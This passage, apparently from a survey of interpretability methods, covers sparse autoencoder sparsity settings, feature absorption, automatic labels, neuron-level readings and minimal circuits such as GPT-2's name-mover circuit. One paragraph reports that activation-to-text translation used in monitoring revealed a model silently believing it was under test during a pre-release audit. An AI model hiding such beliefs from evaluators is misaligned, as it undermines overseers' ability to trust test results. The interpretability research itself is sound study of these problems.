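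This happens even when the limit is only slightly too low. In a smaller model with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractions) and started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. They also prove that when L0 is set below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it always reduces the error. When two concepts tended not to occur together, the latent for one acquired a negative component of the other. They suggest that in a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

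Too many active latents cause a different problem. If an SAE can always use two latents, the skewed dictionary of u − ½v and v − ½u has no higher loss than the correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct one. In the 50-concept model, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Training can also undo the errors from a high L0 more easily. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 ended with the right directions, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. A researcher who is unsure of the right number should therefore probably start high.

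In a toy experiment in Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, SAEs with fewer active latents recovered more of the directions a network uses to represent concepts. The network compresses 32 concepts into eight numbers, keeping the 22 most important. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network's activity with different limits on active latents, and counted how many of the 22 directions each one recovered.

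| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Directions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The SAE with the worst reconstruction was the only one to find all the concepts. This agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*, because all four limits on active latents were too high and lowering the limit brought the SAE closer to the true number. Each concept was present in 5% of inputs, so on average about 1.1 of the 22 were active. Reconstruction error was a bad guide in both experiments. In this one, it was lower when L0 was too high, and in *Sparse but Wrong*, it was lower for wrong directions when L0 was too low.

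Because nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing it. If latents contain pieces of the same concepts, their directions will overlap, so the average overlap between pairs of latents should be smallest when L0 is right. In the toy model it was smallest at 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen using this measure matched the one at which a handful of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The evidence from Gemma is less direct than the evidence from the toy models, because people chose the concepts used in the detection tests. Other researchers choose between dictionaries by description length, which also counts the bits needed to record which latents fired.

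### Whether the model's output depends on a latent

A latent whose direction matches a concept might not fire when that concept is present, because the decoder sets the direction and the encoder determines when the latent fires. Researchers often still count the concept as recovered based on direction alone, ignoring the sign. Bal tested whether matching latents fire by ablating the best match for each of the 22 concepts in the toy network. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 latents never fired when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE.

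The failures in the well-trained SAE come from how the network stores concepts. It sometimes saves space by representing two concepts as opposite directions along the same line. A latent along that line matches both almost perfectly if the sign is ignored, but it can fire for only one of them. Ablating the latent has no effect on the other concept, yet pushing the network's activity along the line still changes it. Someone could therefore use the latent to control that other concept but not to detect it.

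Bal also tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Only seven had a well-aligned latent, and one of those latents was inert, but seven is too few to give a meaningful rate of inert latents. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a list of nearest matches can look informative even when it means very little.

Much larger tests are possible for latents that respond to a single word, because it is clear what they should do. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from six models for latents of this kind. They set these latents to zero and measured the change in the word's logit, which is the model's score for the word before scores are converted into probabilities. They did this at every layer for seven combinations of model and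 SAE, 208 layers in all. Zeroing the latents lowered the word's logit significantly in 178 of those layers.

Single-word latents usually have an effect, but for many of them it is very small. The word's logit fell by an average of 0.52 for numbers and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. If the other logits stay the same, these falls cut the odds of the word by about 41% and 6%. Only 13% of the noun latents changed the logit by more than 0.1.

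The effect also depended on the SAE family. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96–98% of cases after the deletion, while latents from two other families were harder to replace. This looks like the backup problem from the four-input model, where other inputs preserved the answer after one was removed. Either the language model has several routes to the word, or the SAE has spread one route over several latents. In both cases, a short explanation that named a single LlamaScope latent would leave out the other latents involved. Cho and colleagues could not attribute the difference to the activation function alone, and they advise checking whether results depend on the SAE family.

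A third kind of test replaces the whole activity a with the reconstruction â and lets the model carry on from there. It resembles the sufficiency test for rationales, applied to all the active latents at once. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use it to derive a guarantee of the form

loss of the model ≤ loss of the substitute + average gap between the two + an allowance for unfamiliar latents

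plus a margin for the limited size of the sample. The allowance covers new inputs that need latents outside a pool collected beforehand. They count the guarantee as informative when the right-hand side is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, and they reached this for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The standard is quite low, since a uniform guess among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens costs more than 15 bits per token.

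Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that they certify the representation as a whole, not the meaning or causal role of single latents. The merged dictionary from the "short" example would pass their test with no gap because its reconstruction is perfect, even though the interpretation of its latents is wrong.

### What a label of a few words leaves out

Most people who use an SAE read its labels and never look at its directions. For each latent, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model labels it with a phrase describing what those passages have in common. Researchers label individual neurons the same way.

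The label then needs a score. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scores neuron descriptions in three ways that would work equally well for latents. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire somewhere in a passage. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. In input synthesis, it writes text meant to make the neuron fire. These tests resemble simulatability, except that the observer predicts the activity of one unit instead of the model's answer.

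Detection tests can be too easy to expose an overly broad label. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy at telling passages that make a neuron fire from random text. If someone labelled latent 1085 "words about size" when it responds only to "short", the label would do nearly as well as the correct one in a test with 50 passages containing "short" and 50 random ones, because few random passages are about size. The test would need passages with "tall" and "tiny" to show the error. Writing a label to cover a set of examples doesn't ensure that it excludes near misses, so labels can easily be too general and still score well.

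Single-word latents give some idea of how often this happens, because the right label is obvious. Cho and colleagues found that 64% of the automatic labels for such latents in GPT-2 small contained the word. The share was 81% under a stricter definition of a single-word latent and 52% under a looser one. A label that omits the word may still be true, but someone who read only that label would expect the latent to fire on words that don't activate it.

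The strongest examples also can't show where a latent fails to fire. The word "short" would never appear among the passages that activate latent 6510, so a language model that sees only those passages can't detect the exception. Absorption therefore produces labels that look right but are too broad. Finding the exception requires testing the label on S words chosen without looking at what activates the latent.

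Labels based on what makes a unit fire can also miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" to the model's prediction. It does so for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, so the neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, and its automatic description does not mention "John". A description of its output would need only that one word. The problem was that the label described the neuron's inputs, so more words about them would not have helped.

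A longer label can help when a unit has several uses or known exceptions. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that is mostly about Colorado and occasionally about tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good label for nearly every case, but "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" is right more often and only three words longer. An accurate label for latent 6510 would be much longer and would no longer describe a concept, because it would have to list every S word that some other latent has absorbed.

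Longer labels could also cover weak activations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron in a language model that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and further technology of the period. "The Titanic" describes only the strong responses. The cost of leaving out the rest depends on how much the weak ones affect the model, and Tigges and colleagues found that the effect was modest. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and set the rest to zero on each pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. (They left alone one group of neurons that is always in use.)

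They also tested the descriptions directly by removing a neuron and putting back the activity that a language model predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so short descriptions seem to work best where the activity matters most. But a weak activation that matters only in rare cases, such as when a model is about to do something harmful, would barely change the average loss on ordinary text, and a person might care about that activation more than all the others.

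### The case for reading neurons directly

The problems with L0 and absorption arise because researchers study the model through a second network. They accepted this because single neurons seemed impossible to read. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same work, the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

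In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce some of the original evidence, argued that the field had misread it. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 was hard to read because of ordinary design faults. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in its size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also argues that language model neurons that seem to detect an arbitrary mixture mostly started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

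From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, counting "the Titanic and the technology of its time" as one job raises the share of poles with one main job, but it also makes the label broader. We therefore can't tell from the estimate whether the short labels are faithful. The predictions from descriptions are better evidence, because they can be checked against the neuron's actual activity.

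Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at outputs. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running activity. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so the "John" neuron is more typical than it looks. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so even though each could be readable, a short list of them would be an incomplete account of how the model recalled the fact.

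Neurons can't give a concise explanation if too many of them are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. But the 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept is still 320 out of 4,096 in each layer on each token, compared with an L0 of 59 for the SAE that contained latent 6510. This comparison is only rough because the two models differ, but nobody could read 320 labels per layer for every token of a long text.

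*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons models of different sizes had to keep when their loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. Whether larger models are easier to explain therefore depends on which measure is used, and what matters to a person reading the explanation is the number.

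The results also vary with the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Explanations built from these components were more complete and easier for people to interpret than those built from neurons. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet has architectural faults like InceptionV1's, but that would need testing.

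Neurons seem to work decently in practice, but not outstandingly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also need no extra training, which removes one source of error. If a latent doesn't activate on "short", the reason may lie only in the dictionary and not in the model. This can't happen with a neuron, because it is part of the model, though its label can be wrong just as a latent's can.

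### Translating activity into sentences

Some researchers are now putting less effort into decomposing models into interpretable components. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from this long-term aim and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

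One of these methods is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has the same overall structure as an SAE, but with text in the middle instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model writes a description of a vector of activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

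The text needs no separate labels because it is already in words, and it can combine ideas that an SAE would spread over many latents. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models.

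But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Suppose the first copy writes "the user is a nurse" whenever a conversation mentions hospital shifts, and the second copy has learned to reconstruct hospital-related activity from that sentence. The reconstruction could be very good even when the user is a patient's brother. An SAE has the same fault when its "short" latent carries the letter S, but readers are probably less likely to doubt a false sentence in fluent English than an odd gap in a latent's activations.

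## A circuit in GPT-2 and the parts that minimal circuits leave out

Labels and sentences can describe what a model represents at one layer, but they don't show how the model computed that representation from its input or how it uses it to reach an answer. A circuit should show both by specifying the components involved and the connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies a much-studied circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

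GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it "attends" most to the tokens from which it copies most. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

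### How the heads find "Mary"

A simple way to finish the sentence is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and write down the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes. For comparison, they tested a smaller circuit with 13 of these heads.

| Class of head | Fuller circuit | Smaller circuit | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
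| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 2 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | 2 | Make the same link, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
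| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 0 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) are easy to confuse with the negative name movers, but they help the model reach the right answer by inhibiting attention to "John". The negative name movers count against the right answer, like the inhibitor in the four-input model. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

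Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the output with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been helping to produce the answer, and if it rose, the head had been working against it. Three name movers, which helped, and two negative name movers, which worked against the answer, had the largest effects. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and continued in this way towards the input.

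Testing a circuit on its own requires switching off all the other heads. Setting their outputs to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name should come next but removes any information about which name occurs twice.

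The count of 26 understates the circuit's size because it leaves out GPT-2's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. Wang and colleagues left all of them running. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit is a short account of how names move between positions, but the task also requires other components.

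### Passing the first test and failing the second

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the heads in X run normally. M is the full set of heads, C is the circuit, K is any set of heads from the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K

minimality: for each head v in C, some K without v makes |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large

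A circuit is faithful in this narrow sense if it alone performs as well as the model, a criterion that resembles the sufficiency test for rationales. It is complete if it and the model still perform alike after both are damaged in the same way. It is minimal if each of its heads matters in at least one situation, possibly only when other heads are missing.

Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, and either is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is faithful but incomplete, because if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers through the second route. A circuit with both routes passes all three tests. Each component of the first route counts as necessary because the circuit needs it once the second route is removed.

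The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The 13-head circuit was off by only 0.1, which makes it the better circuit when judged by faithfulness alone, even though it has half as many heads.

The smaller circuit fails on completeness because it lacks the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the whole model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these backup heads compensated. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from the model and from each circuit, the model did much better than the smaller circuit, while the fuller circuit's performance stayed close to the model's.

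The inhibiting heads also affect the first test. Removing both negative name movers from the fuller circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, higher than the model's own. The smaller circuit leaves out some heads that raise the logit difference and others that lower it, and these omissions can partly cancel out. A score close to the model's is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right parts.

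All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, though some only barely. Once the name movers were gone, removing six of the backup heads one by one lowered the logit difference by a further 1.30. Two others changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using an arbitrary cut-off for effect size, so there is no sharp line between a backup head and an irrelevant one.

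Even the fuller circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues could not test all of the roughly 67 million subsets of its 26 heads, so they also searched for damaging ones by adding one head at a time. For the worst set they found, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly in this search. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

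Whether a short account should mention the backup heads depends on its purpose. They do little on an ordinary sentence, so an account of why the model wrote "Mary" this time can omit them without much loss. But that account would badly mislead someone who planned to stop the model from copying names by deleting the name movers.

### Which ablations miss which parts

Backup heads are hard to find because most searches ablate one part at a time while the rest of the model runs normally. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing three ways two components can feed a third. In an AND gate, the third component needs both inputs; in an OR gate, either is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input adds its own contribution.

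They also distinguish two kinds of ablation. Noising runs the model on the original sentence and replaces one activation with its value from an altered sentence. Denoising runs the model on the altered sentence and restores one original activation. The table shows each gate's output and whether changing a single input reveals that the input matters.

| Gate | Both inputs intact | One intact | Neither intact | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
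|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output changes | No change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Output changes | Output changes |

Noising therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. A search that removes parts one after another does slightly better because, after dropping one input of an OR gate, it can't drop the other. The search order determines which input it keeps. Methods that estimate every effect at once from the intact model miss both inputs.

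Chen and colleagues prove that the shortest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. They call a circuit complete if the model fails once the circuit is removed, a test much like comprehensiveness for rationales. The shortest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because removing that one disables the whole gate. Searching for a short, faithful circuit will therefore systematically drop backups, since faithfulness doesn't require the remaining OR connections.

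Most existing searches use noising. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three of them and compared the new circuits with old ones that had the same number of connections, on three tasks including the one with Mary and John. Removing the new circuits from GPT-2 small damaged its performance more than removing the old ones did, so the new circuits contained more of what the model relied on. On their own, the new circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the old ones, so the usual faithfulness score would not have revealed the improvement.

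Combining the two ablations also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times from different random starts. With one search method and 1,000 connections, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another in about 90 more places than circuits found by combining the two ablations. In GPT-2, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that a small circuit often includes one of several interchangeable heads more or less by accident.

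### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers who call a circuit minimal may mean quite different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four versions and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

The network combines all six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Pairs of identical components cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if combining its own components by XOR also always gives x₂.

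| Kind of minimality | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

If we remove v₁ from the three-component circuit, the other two components cancel and the output is always 0. If we remove either v₂ or v₃, nothing cancels the other, and the output is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Each component therefore looks essential when we remove only that one, but we can remove v₂ and v₃ together because v₁ gives the right output by itself.

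The example also shows that different circuits can be minimal for the same behavior. The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which equals x₂. It shares no component with {v₁}, but both circuits are exactly faithful, and removing any component from either would make it unfaithful.

The stronger versions take more work. In a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of log n tests, and finding a locally minimal one takes on the order of n². A simple search that drops parts one by one reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Inhibitors can break this condition. If we call a GPT-2 circuit faithful when its logit difference is within 0.2 of the model's, the 13-head circuit passes, but adding the other 13 heads makes it fail.

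Wang and colleagues use another definition of minimality, in which a backup can count as necessary once the part it backs up is removed. In the two-route example, the circuit with both routes would fail even the weakest of Hadad and colleagues' definitions, because it still works after losing any single component. Two groups could therefore each report a minimal circuit for the same behaviour, even though one group's definition allows backups and the other's excludes them.

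### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain a dozen sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each unpleasant one, and then a new sentence to label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

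In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads, called writers, store the class of each example sentence at its label. About 90 heads, called readers, then compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels of the examples that match. The readers give more weight to recent examples. Another 24 heads, called brakes, correct for this by making the most recent label less likely.

Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2, the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

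To test the circuit, they left the heads they had identified unchanged and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. They did this only at the final token, where the model chooses its answer. The earlier tokens ran as usual, so the test covers how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them. The table shows the margins for two kinds of label.

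| Heads running normally at the final token | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, although in this version of the test they kept 49% for one kind of label and 59% for the other. They then added 110 heads found by testing meaningful words as labels. The resulting circuit had more than twice the margin of the intact model. It still left out some heads in the later layers that, together, suppressed the answer.

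Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a result above the model's is an error, just as a shortfall is. The 189-head circuit differs from the model by 0.89 and 1.26, more than the 79-head circuit (0.28 and 0.47) and even the version with no heads running (0.69 and 0.95). Someone who relied on the 189-head circuit would greatly overestimate the model's confidence in its answers and would probably fail to predict some of its mistakes.

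Gao and Gao regard the circuit as complete within the layers where the model does this task. That seems fair if the question is which heads are enough to get the right answer. It is less convincing as a claim about how the model arrives at its actual answer, because the circuit leaves out parts that act as brakes in that process.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses separate scores for these two questions. One rewards circuits made of components that help the model do the task, and a higher score is always better. The other measures how far the circuit's preference for the right answer is from the model's, so the best score is 0, and components that inhibit the right answer count as much as those that help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the second score when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted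 behaviour.

Gao and Gao gave up on finding a minimal set of heads because no single reader or brake was necessary. Removing the most important reader lowered the margin by 0.09, while removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. No head directly added more than 0.2 to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. When they changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the answer, and 46 accounted for 80%. They therefore described what each group of heads reads and writes, and compared each group with random groups of the same size. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which is more lenient because it allows for other heads being missing.

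They tested whether a few heads could replace many by removing 17 of the 20 readers. The margin fell by 0.89 for one kind of label and 0.50 for the other. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three readers reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. The other 17 must carry information that these three lack, and an explanation naming only the three would omit it.

### What replaces the missing parts

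Gao and Gao's results depended heavily on what they substituted for the other heads' outputs. When they used averages over ordinary text, the heads they had identified did no better than random heads or no heads. In an early version of the test, they accidentally mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which shifted some margins by as much as 1.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same sensitivity in the GPT-2 circuit. They tried ablating connections instead of whole heads, using values from a single altered sentence instead of averages, and ablating at every token instead of only at those where the circuit doesn't use the head. The circuit's original score was 87% of the model's logit difference, but under other reasonable choices it rose above 100% or fell below 0%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues'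 description of the circuit gave a typical score well over 100%.

Even the way of averaging affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The totals are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% on average, although it is wrong about both sentences. If we instead calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit, and that scores varied widely between sentences. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

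Miller and colleagues also showed that two ablations can both be right. They used a tiny, hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the position information, so the connection seems essential. Whether a minimal circuit should include it depends on whether finding the position is part of the task. When they defined the correct circuit by the same ablation that the search used, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

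In GPT-2, replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains only how the model chooses between names. Setting those outputs to zero instead would also bring into the circuit the parts that make the model predict a name. A claim that 26 heads complete the sentence is therefore unclear unless the researchers state which ablation they used.

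### Latents just below the cut-off

Some newer circuits are made up of latents from a learned dictionary instead of attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component and then traces the computation on one prompt. The resulting attribution graph shows how strongly each active latent influences later ones. It leaves out latents that are inactive on the prompt.

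Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows how much an attribution graph can leave out before anyone trims it to make it readable. Li studied graphs that connect an SAE at one layer to another at the next. In the main pair, each TopK SAE keeps only the 16 highest-scoring of its 32,768 latents on each token, and this limit causes the omission.

Suppose the 16th latent has a score of 0.50 and the 17th has 0.49. A researcher switches off a latent in the earlier layer, and the score of the 16th falls to 0.48. The 17th now takes its place, so the first drops from 0.50 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 0.49. The graph predicts only that the first falls by 0.02, and it doesn't include the second.

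On five pairs of public SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the SAE's output. Li corrected the graph by predicting the new score of every latent and choosing the top 16 again. On the main pair, the typical error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

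The corrected graph predicted the SAE better but the model worse. Li tested how well each graph predicts the effect of switching off a latent on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the corrected one, and 0.237 for predicting no change. The sudden jumps are larger than the change in the model's activity, and inside the model the excess is cancelled by a change in the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE therefore produces some of what the ordinary graph leaves out, and those effects don't play the same role in the model. Li tested the model's output on only one task and one pair of SAEs, so the result could differ for others.

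The cut-off also affects comparisons between graphs. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starts and measured how much of one graph could be reconstructed from another. This fell from 85% when the second graph included all its latents to 47% when it included only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two short graphs can therefore look quite different even when the fuller graphs are largely similar.

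### What a small circuit is good for

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They tested passages in which John and Mary go to the store, a separate sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model scored the wrong name higher than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

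The prediction relies on the heads that detect duplicates, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the 13-head circuit includes heads of all three kinds. The prediction doesn't depend on the backup or inhibiting heads. An incomplete circuit can therefore support a correct and testable claim about a stated task. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

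Small circuits can also be more precise than large ones. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a search that can remove single neurons as well as whole components. The search found smaller circuits that still performed the task, and many neurons inside supposedly important components were irrelevant. Leaving those neurons out makes the explanation shorter and more accurate about which parts the model uses for the task.

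A guarantee of faithfulness also doesn't have to make a circuit much larger. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of finding circuits in small image classifiers. One checked faithfulness on sample images, and the other used a program to prove that the circuit stays close to the model for every small change to those images. On CIFAR-10, the circuits checked on samples had 16.5 components on average, and only 46.5% of these circuits stayed close to the model under all such changes. The proven circuits all did, with an average of 19.2 components. Finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes on average, instead of a fraction of a second, and the proofs are not yet practical for large language models.

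Another option is to change the model so that a small circuit is enough. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between removing connections and retraining the model. The resulting circuits with 16 connections or fewer kept an accuracy of 0.965 on the chosen task. Removing the same number of connections all at once and then retraining gave an accuracy of 0.026. As with networks trained to give short sufficient reasons, the circuit explains the altered model, not the original. The choice of circuit could still be arbitrary if another head in the same layer would have worked just as well.

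## Shorter descriptions and shorter proofs as evidence of understanding

A circuit without its backup heads can still score well on faithfulness, because the score does not penalize leaving them out. The best argument for concise explanations relies on scores that do penalize omissions. If an explanation is short and needs few corrections, that is evidence that it has captured a pattern in the model.

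### Counting the corrections

Suppose someone wants to send a colleague the four-input model's answers to a long list of inputs. The colleague has the inputs but not the model. The sender can use one bit per answer, or send a rule and then correct the cases it gets wrong. The cost of the second method is the rule's two-part description length:

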